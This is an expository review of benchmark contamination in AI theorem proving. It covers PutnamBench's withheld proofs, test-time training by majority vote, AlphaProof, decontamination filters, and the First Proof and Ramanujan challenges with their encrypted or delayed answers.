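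How much a model gains from a known argument depends on the problem. In 1988 B1, the only hard step is choosing the three numbers. COPRA, which has GPT-4 propose proof steps and can undo bad ones, first tried 1, 1 and ab − 1 when it attempted B1 in Rocq. It finished the proof only after backtracking and choosing 1, a − 1 and b − 1. A model that remembers Scholes's one-line solution can skip this search. In 2008 B5, a model that remembers the trick with the slopes still has to write out the limit, the continuity argument and the final case check in Lean.

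In 2024, this second stage was a barrier. Tsoukalas and colleagues tested a method called Draft, Sketch and Prove, in which a language model writes an informal proof and turns it into a formal outline, and an automated tool then fills the gaps. It proved 4 of the 640 Isabelle theorems. *Beyond the Library* (2026) reports on a newer system, built on Claude Opus 4.7, that also writes an informal proof and then formalises it. It solved all 32 problems in a random sample from PutnamBench. Nobody gave it a human solution, but the experiment cannot show whether its informal proofs came from reasoning or from memory. Either way, a model that remembers an informal solution can now probably turn it into a formal proof, so the reassurance that Tsoukalas and colleagues offered in 2024 no longer holds.

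Some evidence suggests that models remember informal Putnam material. *Putnam-AXIOM* (Gulati et al.) tested models on original Putnam problems and altered versions. OpenAI's o1-preview answered 41.9% of the originals correctly, and its accuracy fell by almost half, in relative terms, on the altered versions. Gulati et al. suspect memorisation, but these scores count final answers, and a model can remember an answer without remembering the proof.

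*An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) puts the risk lower. It compiles 1,051 Putnam problems from 1938 to 2024. Most of those from before 2017 came from four books that the publisher distributes only as scanned print, so the paper argues that accurate machine-readable copies of the problems and solutions were never part of a standard web crawl. This is too optimistic. For example, a solution to B1 appeared on Scholes's web page in 1998. A model developer could also convert the books to text with character-recognition software, as was done for the paper.

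Another option is to accept that the ideas are public and test only the formalisation. Lean-eval's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard* prefers problems that already have a public informal solution. It is meant to test whether a model can turn difficult but known mathematics into Lean, so a model that has read the solution has not spoiled the test. It also allows formal proofs to be public. Comparator checks submissions automatically, and the leaderboard links to public proofs where they exist.

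### A benchmark without textbook solutions

Software verification offers problems whose informal solutions are not in any textbook. To verify a program, engineers write down what it should do, and a tool generates logical statements, called verification conditions, that together imply the program does it. For example, one condition might be that the result of a certain multiplication can never exceed the largest number the computer can store.

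*Neural Theorem Proving for Verification Conditions* (Xu, Luan et al., January 2026) introduces NTP4VC, a benchmark of 600 verification conditions selected from more than 7,500 and translated into Lean, Isabelle and Rocq. Half come from small programs that implement well-known algorithms and data structures, and half from C code in real projects such as the Linux kernel.

All the conditions came from programs that engineers had already verified, so existing automatic provers could handle nearly all of them. To make them harder, the researchers deleted the engineers' annotations, which are hints about which intermediate facts to prove first. On one set of examples, this cut the success rate of the strongest automatic tool from about 99% to about 62%. They then filled the benchmark mostly with conditions that this tool could not prove.

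Xu, Luan and colleagues give several reasons why contamination is very unlikely:

- Verification tools generate the conditions when they need them and do not normally store or publish them, so even the statements are rare in training data.
- Most of the conditions defeat existing automatic provers once the hints are gone, so no proof of them has ever existed.
- Even for the original conditions, the tool Why3 records only which prover succeeded, and does not store the proof.

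This is a better case than PutnamBench's, because the informal proofs are missing as well as the formal ones, but it still has gaps. The automatic tool can prove 22% of the 600 conditions, so the second reason does not apply to those. The deleted hints also remain in the public source code, and they are the closest equivalent to a published Putnam solution because they show which intermediate facts to prove. The researchers reply that a model trained on the source code could not easily work out the conditions from it. But the model receives the condition during the test anyway, and a memorized hint might still help it prove that condition.

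*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) makes a similar but more cautious argument about CLEVER, another verification benchmark, which asks models to write programs in Lean and prove them correct. CLEVER's creators released complete correctness proofs for only 4 of its 161 entries, which the paper cites as a reason to think that models had little formal material to memorise. The paper adds that this does not prove that there was no contamination, and that a model might still benefit from having seen how the benchmark phrases its specifications.

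A claim that no proof exists also goes out of date as soon as provers improve. By October 2026, Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues had proved or disproved 597 of the 600 NTP4VC conditions (*Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, 2026). Anyone who tests a new model on NTP4VC now has to ask who holds those proofs and whether any training data includes them.

### A request binds only those who honour it

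PutnamBench cannot enforce its request. It released the Lean and Isabelle files under the Apache 2.0 licence and the Rocq files under the MIT licence. Both licences let people copy, change and redistribute the files, so anyone may legally add a proof to one and post it online. The team can refuse entries to its leaderboard, but that matters only to people who want to be listed there.

Some developers have complied with the request to keep proofs private. The Kimina Prover team proved ten PutnamBench problems in 2025 and, according to Yousefzadeh and Cao, withheld the proofs because of the request. It did publish new proofs of miniF2F problems, so it had no general objection to releasing proofs.

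Others can publish proofs of the same problems without using PutnamBench. Axiom Math received the 2025 Putnam problems from an official proctor on the day of the exam, and its prover solved all 12 in Lean, eight of them within the exam time. Axiom (2026) released the proofs the following January. The proof of A3 is 1,333 lines long, according to Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025*. PutnamBench contains the same 12 problems, as *h1* (2026) mentions. Even if PutnamBench's Lean statements are worded differently from Axiom's, a model could learn most of what it needs to prove them from the public proofs.

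Experiments by Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that one public copy does not make a long proof easy for a model to recite. But once a proof is online, neither its author nor the benchmark's creators can control how often other people repost it, and keeping other proofs of that problem private no longer protects it.

The request also does not stop developers from using proofs in private. A company can train its next model on the proofs its prover finds without publishing any of them. Logical Intelligence has proofs of all 672 Lean problems, and so does Lwin (2026), in *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification*. To prevent leaks during the test, Lwin removed the benchmark files that carry reference solutions and restricted what the prover could access. Lwin calls this "runtime blindness" and notes that the term does not cover the model's training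 data. The model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and an outside tester cannot find out whether it had trained on earlier proofs of the same problems.

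## What can a model still gain from a problem statement alone?

A developer who wants a higher score on a benchmark with withheld proofs can train a model using only the problem statements. Reading a statement probably teaches the model little, since a model trained on the 1988 Putnam problem sheet has no proof of B1 to recite. But even if nobody else has written a solution, the developer can make the model attempt the problem thousands of times and train it on the good attempts, provided there is some way of telling them from the bad ones.

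### Voting in place of an answer key

Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems usually rewards a model when its final answer matches an answer key. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, replaced the key with a vote. The name stands for test-time reinforcement learning, and the method repeats four steps:

1. The model answers a problem 64 times.
2. A program extracts the final answers and picks the most common one. This is the pseudo-label, an answer that the training treats as correct although nobody has checked it.
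3. Each attempt earns a reward of 1 if its answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it does not.
4. Training on 32 of the 64 attempts makes the rewarded answers more likely.

The researchers trained models on the test questions themselves, going through MATH-500 10 times and AIME 2024 80 times, then scored each model on the same questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC (an easier US contest) | MATH-500 |
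|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 35.6% → 68.1% | 46.7% → 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6% → 10.0% | 23.3% → 32.3% | 48.6% → 63.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | 51.7% → 69.2% | 81.6% → 88.9% | 89.6% → 90.9% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.8% → 0% | 15.4% → 24.8% | 40.8% → 51.0% |

The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 with the benchmark's real answer key. The training curve almost coincided with the one from training without the key, so hiding the answers gave hardly any protection in this experiment.

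That comparison probably exaggerates the danger, because *Reasoning or Memorization?* found that the same model could complete more than half of the MATH-500 problems from memory. If it had also seen the answers, the vote may have helped it recall them. But the Llama and Mistral models also made smaller but still substantial gains on MATH-500, which contamination of the Qwen models cannot explain.

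A simple case shows why voting works. Suppose a model makes 64 independent attempts at a problem, and each attempt gives either the right answer or the same wrong one. If each attempt has a 60% chance of being right, the right answer wins the vote 93% of the time, loses 4% of the time and ties in the remaining 3%. Training then usually pushes the model further towards the right answer. If each attempt has only a 40% chance of being right, the wrong answer wins 93% of the time, and training usually makes the model worse.

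Real models tend to make many different mistakes, which helps the right answer win the vote. If the right answer has a 40% share and twelve wrong answers have 5% each, the right answer gets about 26 of the 64 votes and each wrong one gets about three.

When mistakes are scattered, even a wrong pseudo-label produces many correct rewards. Suppose that out of 64 attempts, 11 give the same wrong answer, 5 give the right answer, and the other 48 all give different wrong answers. The wrong answer with 11 votes becomes the pseudo-label, but the 48 scattered attempts correctly get a reward of 0, so 75% of the rewards are correct. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". When Qwen2.5-Math-7B started training on AIME 2024, the pseudo-label was right for only 37% of the problems, but 92% of the rewards were correct. The 92% figure makes the method look safer than it is. In the example, every attempt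 that earns a 1 is wrong, so training still favours a wrong answer.

Before any training, the model's most common answer to each problem would have scored about 37% on AIME 2024. After training, the model scored 40.2% with single attempts. Most of the gain therefore came from teaching it to give in one attempt an answer it could already find by voting. On AMC, however, the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B ended more than 20 points above its original voting score. As the model improved, its votes became more accurate and gave it better pseudo-labels to learn from.

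### When the vote reinforces mistakes

A model's average score can rise while it gets worse at many of the problems. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked individual problems from AIME 2025 and MATH-500 while three small models trained on answers chosen by their own votes. The models could already solve 44.5% of the problems and kept solving them. They got worse at another 21.6% that they could solve at the start, and learned to solve only 0.7% that had been out of reach.

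The damage depended heavily on the model. Llama-3.2-3B got worse at 53.8% of the MATH-500 problems, and Qwen3-4B at only 0.8%. Even so, Llama's average on MATH-500 rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, because it became more reliable on problems it could already solve.

On the MATH-500 problems that Llama ended up failing, the right answer won about 58% of the votes held early in training, but almost none of those held in the last third. Lin and colleagues found that the winning answer keeps changing from one training step to the next before it settles, a warning sign that can be spotted without an answer key. Their remedy reduces rewards while the winner is unstable, gives a small reward to well-supported minority answers, and often skips problems whose vote has settled after a contest. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on AIME 2025 to 24.1%, compared with 15.6% for plain voting.

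Voting works worst when many attempts make the same mistake. *CoRE* (Mehrish and Vascon, 2026) lets a smaller group of matching answers win if its reasoning is more consistent and the model was more confident in it. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Du, Huang and Li, 2026) rewards every answer according to how often it occurs and how uncertain the model was, so a right answer that appears four times still earns something when a wrong one appears seven times. Both methods beat plain voting on average, but CoRE's advantage was small. Across 42 combinations of model and benchmark, it gained 21.7 points and plain voting gained 20.4.

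Voting helps least on hard problems. When Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on each difficulty level of MATH-500, it gained 45.4 points on the easiest level and 16.8 on the hardest. The method also needs final answers that a program can compare, so it does not work for proofs.

### Lean as the source of reward

For formal proofs, Lean can take the place of the vote, and it works much better because a correct proof doesn't need a majority.

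Suppose a model proves a theorem once in 1,000 attempts on average. The chance that at least one of 4,096 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁹⁶, or about 98%. A vote would never pick out a proof this rare, but Lean can check every attempt automatically, and the developer can add the correct proof to the training data. After enough training on it, the model may produce the proof on the first attempt. Leaking only the statement can therefore lead to solution leakage, with a solution the model wrote itself.

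Provers could learn from statements without proofs before today's large provers existed. In *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving*, Lample, Lachaux and colleagues (2022) tested a prover on theorems in Metamath, another formal proof language. It proved 65.4% of a held-out set after training on human proofs of other theorems, and 82.6% after further training on its own attempts at the held-out statements.

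Google DeepMind's prover AlphaProof is the best-documented recent case of a model learning from problem statements alone. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove about 80 million Lean statements, which a language model had translated from about a million problems written in ordinary language. It trained on the proofs and disproofs that Lean accepted. The researchers also included PutnamBench statements in the training set, but reserved 189 problems from even-numbered years since 1990 for testing.

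When search alone did not solve a test problem, AlphaProof went through a second round of training for that problem. A language model wrote hundreds of thousands of variants of the statement, including easier cases, generalisations and possible intermediate steps, and AlphaProof trained on these together with the original. Putnam 1988 B1, for example, is to show that every product ab of integers greater than 1 can be written as xy + xz + yz + 1, where x, y and z are positive integers. A useful variant might set a = 2, which is solved by x = 1, y = b − 1 and z = 1. With a = 3, the solution is x = 2, y = b − 1 and z = 1, and the general solution x = a − 1, y = b − 1 and z = 1 is then easy to guess.

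| Method | Average computing per problem | Share of the 189 Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Search only | 2 minutes on one TPU (Google's AI chip) | 27.9% |
| Search only | 12 TPU-hours | 39.4% |
| With training on variants | 50 TPU-days | 45.5% |
| With training on variants | 500 TPU-days | 56.1% |

Some of the gain in the last row may come from extra computing, since 500 TPU-days is 1,000 times as much as 12 TPU-hours, and a 360-fold increase had already added 11.5 points with search alone. Either way, AlphaProof did not need anyone else's proofs of the test problems.

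Lean can also help find a withheld final answer. For the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a language model generated 500 candidate answers to each problem that asked for one, and AlphaProof tried to disprove them in Lean. Searching for at most 10 minutes per candidate, it eliminated 99% of the wrong answers for problem 1 and 98% for problem 2, but only 7% for problem 6.

Other developers keep both the statements and the proofs of benchmark problems out of training. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) reports discarding any training example that matches a miniF2F or PutnamBench problem in any of five checks.

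### Solutions that other people post

Publishing a problem statement also lets other people solve the problem and post their work, as Axiom Math did with the 2025 Putnam. Even developers who try to respect the wishes of PutnamBench's maintainers can lose control of a proof. In *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)*, a thread on the Lean community's forum, Wieser (2025) explained that the AlphaProof team had released its Putnam proofs only as a PDF, not as plain text, because Tsoukalas had worried about leakage. Less than five hours earlier, a reader had pasted the complete proof of Putnam 2018 B5 into the same public thread to ask why it no longer worked in a newer version of Lean.

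Lean and its mathematical library change, so a model that recites an old leaked proof exactly may fail the check. But a model that has learned the proof's main steps may only have to replace an outdated command.

Developers can also turn one posted proof into many training documents. *daVinci-Prover* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes training data for a Lean prover assembled from several public collections of problems and proofs, including material from Art of Problem Solving, an online community for discussing competition problems. A language model split proofs into smaller lemmas and wrote explanations of how to repair failed attempts. A separate process replayed proofs in Lean and tested different next steps.

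Schaeffer and colleagues found that a model can recite a solution only after training on many copies of it. A proof that appears once on the web may appear several times, in different forms, in a training set that includes material derived from it. Zhu and colleagues therefore remove everything derived from an example if that example overlaps with a test problem.

### Training for the type of test

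A developer can also study the public statements to see which topics and formats come up, then train on similar material without using any of the problems. AlphaProof's developers added about 100 elementary theorems and some specialised commands to its Lean library, partly to support IMO-style problems. One command simplifies expressions such as "the numerator of 3/4" to 3. Many of these additions are now in Lean's public library, where any prover can use them. Harmonic's *Aristotle* (2025) reports that the company fine-tuned its prover for contest mathematics before the 2025 IMO, in addition to training it on other formal mathematics.

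Practice with the test's format can help a model more than general practice. Zhu and colleagues' prover uses a fixed set of tools to edit files, search Lean's library and check proofs. They compared two kinds of extra training for a 9-billion-parameter model. One taught general proving skills, and the other consisted of sessions in which a model used tools much as it would in the test.

| Extra training | Amount (tokens) | miniF2F | FATE-M (algebra exercises) | ProofNet (undergraduate theorems) |
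|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 87.4% | 88.4% | 42.9% |
| General proving skills | 25.3 billion | 87.8% | 89.8% | 43.6% |
| Sessions with the tools | 8.4 billion | 88.8% | 92.2% | 43.5% |

The tool sessions helped more on two of the three benchmarks with a third of the data. The differences are small, and learning to use a proof checker is itself a useful skill.

Changes to the test set-up can matter much more than this training. When the same researchers let a 35-billion-parameter model compress its earlier work instead of stopping when it ran out of space, its score on FATE-H, a harder algebra benchmark, rose from 16.3% to 42.0% with no change to the model itself. A reader who compares two provers' scores therefore needs to know their tools and memory limits as well as their training data.

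### Removing test problems by matching statements

Because the statements are public, a developer who wants to avoid training on them can search the training data for them, but it is difficult to decide what counts as a match.

Zhu and colleagues chose strict rules for matching data to benchmark problems. For Lean data, they remove comments and proofs, standardise the characters, replace the theorem's name with a neutral one and look for an exact match with a benchmark statement. A match counts automatically only if the statement has at least 20 tokens and 80 characters, since short statements can coincide by chance. For ordinary text, the whole problem must match after they standardise the characters and mathematical notation, and it must contain at least 12 meaningful tokens. Identical raw files and records showing that an item came from a benchmark also count. A person reviews cases that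 are merely similar.

These rules found 29 of the 2,137 test problems in the data for mid-training, the stage between pre-training and post-training:

| Benchmark | Share of problems found | Number found |
|---|---|---|
| miniF2F | 6.6% | 16 of 244 |
| MathOlympiadBench | 2.5% | 9 of 360 |
| ProofNet | 1.1% | 2 of 186 |
| ProverBench | 0.3% | 1 of 325 |
| PutnamBench | 0.1% | 1 of 672 |
| FATE (three sets) | 0% | none of 350 |
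| All | 1.4% | 29 of 2,137 |

The researchers removed the matching examples, which made up at most 0.034% of the training text. But the true overlap may well have been larger. The rule would catch a copy of the Lean statement of B1 under another theorem name, but apparently not if the copy also called the two numbers m and n instead of a and b, because the rule does not standardise variable names. Automatic matching would also miss a Putnam problem retyped on a forum in slightly different words.

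Pythagoras-Prover's checks are broader. One compares the structure of Lean statements while ignoring variable names, so it would find the version with m and n. Another flags any run of tokens shared with a benchmark, if it is at least 10 tokens long in ordinary text or 5 in Lean code. A third compares the outlines of proofs, with names and numbers removed. This check needs the benchmark's proofs, so it can do little for PutnamBench, whose proofs are mostly unpublished. Withholding proofs makes it harder for a careful developer to notice that a training set contains a benchmark problem's proof under an altered statement.

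Looser rules catch more copies but also delete harmless material. *MathForm* (2026), which presents a model that translates problems into Lean, removes any training example that shares a run of 13 tokens with a test item. Many unrelated problems begin with "Let f be a function from the real numbers to the real numbers", which is already 13 words long. *Improving Lean4 Autoformalization via Cycle Consistency Fine-tuning* (2026) instead uses a similarity score that gives more weight to rare words. For each PutnamBench problem, it removes any of the four closest training examples that score above 0.5. This can find a reworded copy, but if a problem has more than four copies, some will stay in the data.

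Paraphrases remain the main weakness. In *TTVS*, Bai, Li and colleagues (2026) had models reword the test questions and train on the reworded versions, again with answers chosen by vote. Qwen3-4B's score on AIME 2024 rose from 10.0% to 36.7%, compared with 26.7% when it trained on the original questions alone. The researchers disclosed their method, but if another developer mixed such reworded questions into a training set, an exact-match filter would find none of them.

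A filter is also limited to the data that a developer has. Zhu and colleagues started with Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models, which were already pre-trained, and checked only the data they added. They generated much of that data with a DeepSeek model whose own training data may have included the test problems.

### Legitimate adaptation and cheating

A model can train on a test problem without cheating. For the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof's developers stopped its main training and fixed its settings before the organisers released the problems. For each problem it solved, AlphaProof then trained for two to three days on variants of the statement. It produced its own proofs of new problems, although it took far longer than the contestants. Harmonic reported that Aristotle also retrained on its own failed attempts during the 2025 IMO.

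Suppose a developer does the same training on PutnamBench before releasing a model, keeps the proofs in the model's memory, and reports how many problems it solves on the first attempt. The training method and the information could be the same as AlphaProof's, but readers would take the score as an estimate of how the model will do on new problems, when it has already solved these. If the developer hides the earlier training, the score is misleading in the same way as a score obtained with leaked solutions.

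The line between the two therefore depends on what the developer claims. If the score is for a complete system, the system may learn during the test, provided that it starts from the statement alone and the developer counts the computing it uses. A fixed model scored on unseen problems must not have been trained on those problems, even without solutions. Training for the general topics and format is compatible with both claims, but with too much of it, the score no longer predicts how the model will do on other kinds of mathematics.

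Zuo and colleagues offer some evidence that training on test questions can improve a model's performance beyond that test. After Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on one benchmark without its answers, it also improved on others. This makes the training more useful, but the model's score on the original benchmark still measures its performance on questions it has practised.

Readers can tell these cases apart only if the developer discloses:

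- whether the model trained on the benchmark's statements or on variants of them, and whether this happened before or during the test;
- where the solutions or rewards came from, such as a vote, Lean, another model or human work;
- the score with and without training during the test, and the computing used per problem in each case;
- whether the model returned to its original state after each problem or carried over what it had learned to the next;
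- which tools the model had, and whether it had practised with them;
- how the developer searched for test problems in the training data, how many turned up, and which data the search did not cover.

Hubert and colleagues disclose most of this for AlphaProof. They list the scores and computing budgets separately, identify the exact version of PutnamBench and say which problems they kept for testing. They say AlphaProof could train on several test problems at once, so work on one may have helped with another. They excluded all Lean code from pre-training, but acknowledge that the web text may have included informal solutions to some of the older competition problems.

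## Do encrypted answers and delayed publication work better?

Training on problem statements takes time. AlphaProof needed two to three days for each Olympiad problem it solved, and developers have had PutnamBench's statements since 2024. A benchmark builder can remove most of that time by announcing an end date for the test and keeping the solutions secret until they are published on that date. First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, tried two versions of this in 2026. In February it published ten problems with encrypted solutions. In its next two rounds it also kept the problems private until it had run the AI systems itself.

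### What an encrypted file proves

The procedure has four steps:

1. The builders write up their solutions.
2. They encrypt the file, which makes it unreadable without a secret key, and post it online next to the readable problems.
3. Anyone can work on the problems for a fixed period.
4. On the announced date, the builders release the key or the readable solutions.

Once the key is published, anyone who saved the file in step 2 can open it and confirm that the solutions existed before the problems became public. The builders cannot change an answer after reading other people's attempts, or present someone else's proof as their own. This assumes that no second key can decrypt the same file to a different text. The file does not prove that the solutions are correct, since the builders could have encrypted a mistaken proof.

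During the window, encryption stops people and models from copying the builders' solutions. Unlike PutnamBench's request to keep proofs private, it does not depend on anyone's goodwill. But someone may still solve a problem and post the proof, or the answer may already be in an old paper that the builders never read.

### Ten questions and a one-week window

In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) posed ten questions based on small results from their own research, in fields from stochastic analysis to numerical linear algebra. Mathematicians often prove such results long before they publish the larger papers that include them. Each proof was about five pages or less. The team encrypted the solutions on 5 February 2026 and released them on 13 February. In between, anyone could try any AI system on the questions, with or without web search. The team asked for complete transcripts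 but did not enforce any rules or grade the answers.

By then the questions had reached two AI companies, because the team had spent a few weeks testing about 20 candidates on Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro to find out how hard they were. It switched off the setting that lets the companies train on users' chats, but Google still kept chats for 3 days and OpenAI for 30. As the team read the terms of service, Google could keep chats for up to three years if its human reviewers had looked at them, and OpenAI could keep them beyond 30 days after removing the link to the user. The team kept its answers private, so only the questions could leak. A company could in principle have seen them early and set a model to work on them. There is no sign that either company did this, but the team could not check.

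In March, the team added an appendix in which each question's author comments on the best answers from a last round of tests, held on 4 and 5 February. The tests used Gemini 3.0 Deep Think and ChatGPT 5.2 Pro with two prompts, one of which told the models not to search the web. Only questions 9 and 10 received a solution that the question's author judged correct or essentially correct. Some of the other attempts answered an easier question. Question 3, for example, asked for a random process that settles into a given distribution without using the formula for that distribution in its rules. The models proposed the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method that starts from that formula.

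Three of the comments concern earlier sources:

- Question 1 is about a probability measure from quantum field theory, and whether shifting it by a smooth function changes which events have probability zero. Martin Hairer, who set the question, had posted a very short sketch of the proof on a personal homepage some time before. ChatGPT's answer quoted this note and wrongly described it as a detailed proof.
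- Question 9 extends a theorem that Joe Kileel had published with two colleagues in 2024. Kileel points out that a model that finds and understands that paper has a head start. The best answer came from the prompt that discouraged web search, but the model could have met the paper in training.
- Question 10 asks for a faster way to analyse a large multi-dimensional table with missing entries. The best answer was more efficient than Tamara Kolda's own. Kolda then searched the literature and found the main idea in an earlier paper, which the model had not cited.

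The team had announced that the answers had never appeared on the internet or in any public forum, but at least an outline of the answer to question 1 and part of the answer to question 10 were already public. Encrypting the solution file could not protect those ideas. The team had also planned to drop any question for which a model found an earlier answer that the authors did not know about, but question 10 stayed in.

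Nobody officially graded the public attempts. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reports that the models together solved at least six of the ten questions. The organisers found some of the AI solutions nearly impossible to check, and could not always tell how much of the work came from a model and how much from the mathematicians guiding it. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the companies' internal efforts did far better than their public models.

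### Why the organisers ran the next tests themselves

Better encryption would not have settled these doubts. For *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) no longer released the problems before the solutions. They collected ten new problems with proofs of up to eight pages and ran every system on their own cloud account. On 10 June 2026 they published the problems, the human and AI solutions, the logs and the referees' reports together.

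Because the problems were private until the test, nobody could coach a model through them or train on them beforehand. A one-week window would have been long enough for the kind of training AlphaProof did. But outsiders saw the problems and solutions on the same day, so without the check that encryption provides, they had to take the organisers' word that the human solutions came first. The organisers did have an expert referee check each human solution before the test, and they asked the problem's author to describe in advance how novel and difficult the proof was.

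The organisers still had to test candidate problems on AI models to screen out the easy ones. This time they used zero data retention, which means the provider does not store the questions or the replies. They asked authors not to discuss the problems with any AI system outside this arrangement. In late April, the authors tried their problems on versions of ChatGPT 5.4 and 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, with a limit of 30 minutes. They sent the queries through OpenRouter, which gives access to many companies' models. None of the models solved any of the ten problems in the final set. The screening did not include ChatGPT 5.5 Pro because it was not available with zero data retention.

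Zero data retention is a promise by the provider that a customer cannot easily verify. The promise matters most during screening, weeks before the real test. It matters less during the test itself, because each system gets only one attempt and the problems become public days later.

The screening removed two candidates. A model immediately reduced one to a result in the literature. For the other, a model's search found a paper from which the result followed quickly, and the problem's author asked to withdraw it. A similar overlap in question 10 of the first batch had gone unnoticed.

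Four systems took the test between 28 May and 1 June. OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro received one prompt per problem. The other three were ProofCouncil from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, the UCLA Moonshot Harness, and Momus from Princeton. These are harnesses, programs that call AI models many times to plan, write and check a proof. The organisers accepted only publicly available models and harnesses whose code they could publish. Each system ran for at most 24 hours without human help. The harnesses could use the internet to call their models and fetch papers.

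About 30 specialists met at Harvard on 4 and 5 June to grade the solutions. The organisers had replaced the systems' names with random animal names, so the specialists did not know which system had written which solution. Two or three referees read each solution and rated it essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or rejected. If a proof contained an error, they counted the revision as minor only if an expert could fix the error so reliably that nobody would need to check the repair. The editors then settled on one verdict per solution. Nature described the test as the first to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

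### Scores and costs

A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. ProofCouncil passed six problems, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and the UCLA harness five each, and Momus one. Together, the systems passed seven of the ten problems. ProofCouncil would probably also have passed problem 6, which ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved essentially flawlessly, but errors on OpenAI's side left ProofCouncil without any output for it.

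The third batch ran in October and had proofs of up to 12 pages. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists five systems: OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a new version of ProofCouncil, Anthropic's harness Siege, an academic harness called MerLean, and Humanize. Humanize was the only one built on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Thirty experts scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately.

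The scoring also changed. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Solvers to Research* that an incorrect solution could now receive a negative score, while a blank page or an openly partial result got zero for correctness. This discourages submitting proofs that are probably wrong and would waste the referees' time. A solution passed if its average correctness score was at least 0.5, which allows for small, easily fixed errors.

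ProofCouncil passed nine of the ten problems, GPT-6 Astra seven, MerLean four, Siege three and Humanize none. Each problem was solved by at least one system. Siege left some of its answers blank. Every Humanize solution contained major errors, according to First Proof (2026).

The organisers published these costs:

| Batch | System | Problems passed | Cost of the run | Cost per problem passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
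| 2 (June) | ProofCouncil | 6 | $3,186 | $531 |
| 2 | UCLA Moonshot Harness | 5 | $4,799 | $960 |
| 2 | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 | $117 | $23 |
| 2 | Momus | 1 | $1,014 | $1,014 |
| 3 (October) | ProofCouncil | 9 | $1,888 | $210 |
| 3 | GPT-6 Astra | 7 | $36 | $5 |
| 3 | Humanize | 0 | about $2,000 | – |

ProofCouncil's June figure leaves out problem 6, and the organisers estimated the cost of Momus from list prices. In October, ProofCouncil used GPT-6 Astra as its main model and passed two more problems than Astra did alone, at 52 times the cost. First Proof warns that the price of such systems could become a barrier to basic research.

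First Proof also announced that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model had each solved two more problems than in the previous batch. For ProofCouncil, this is true only if problem 6 counts as solved in June. By the published verdicts, it solved three more. Jiang, Liang and colleagues advise against pooling the two batches because the problems were different and the pass rule had changed. Ten problems are also a small sample. A system that solves 70% of such problems on average has a 15% chance of solving nine or ten in a single batch.

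### The Ramanujan Challenge

The Ramanujan Machine Group, based at the Technion in Haifa, kept First Proof's original design of public problems and encrypted answers. Its paper, *The Ramanujan Challenge For AI* (2026), contains eight formulas for mathematical constants such as π. The group had proved all eight and encrypted the proofs. The paper also includes two conjectures that the group could not prove. The challenge ran from 1 July to 1 August 2026.

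Anyone can test these formulas without seeing the proofs. The first one defines

aₙ = −220n³ − 484n² − 301n − 42

bₙ = 4n²(2n + 1)²(5n − 4)(5n + 6)

and asks for a proof that

a₀ + b₁/(a₁ + b₂/(a₂ + b₃/(a₃ + …))) = 6/(3 − π)

The right-hand side is about −42.37508. Cutting off the left-hand side at a₁ gives −42.37822, at a₂ it gives −42.37505, and at a₃ it gives −42.37508. A computer can continue the comparison for thousands of digits. Such agreement makes it very unlikely that the statement is false, though it doesn't prove it. Most First Proof questions can't be checked this way, so an outsider has to trust that the hidden solution is right.

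The challenge also let entrants show when they had finished without revealing their work. Ramanujan Machine (2026) asked them not to post complete solutions before the deadline, and published a list of submissions with the sender's name, the time and a SHA-256 hash. A SHA-256 hash is a 64-character fingerprint that a program computes from a file. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows how to construct a second file with the same hash. Once an entrant publishes the file, anyone can recompute its hash and confirm when the entrant had it. A benchmark's builders could use a hash in the same way to prove that their solutions existed, without posting an encrypted file.

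When the challenge opened, the leading models could not solve any of the problems from a single prompt. By the deadline, entrants had sent in 228 submissions containing 4,802 pages of proofs and more than a million lines of code. In *Ramanujan Challenge Results*, Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) left out older versions and analysed 137 submissions on the eight formulas. They judged 54 of the written proofs correct and 30 partial, and found major problems in the other 53. Each formula had at least two correct proofs. One of the two conjectures received a complete proof in Lean, and the other is still open.

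These results measure what people can do with AI in a month, and provide little evidence about any one model. Entrants could use any models, help them as much as they liked and try as often as they wanted. About 39% of submissions did not name the AI tools used. The first batch of First Proof had the same weakness, which encryption cannot fix.

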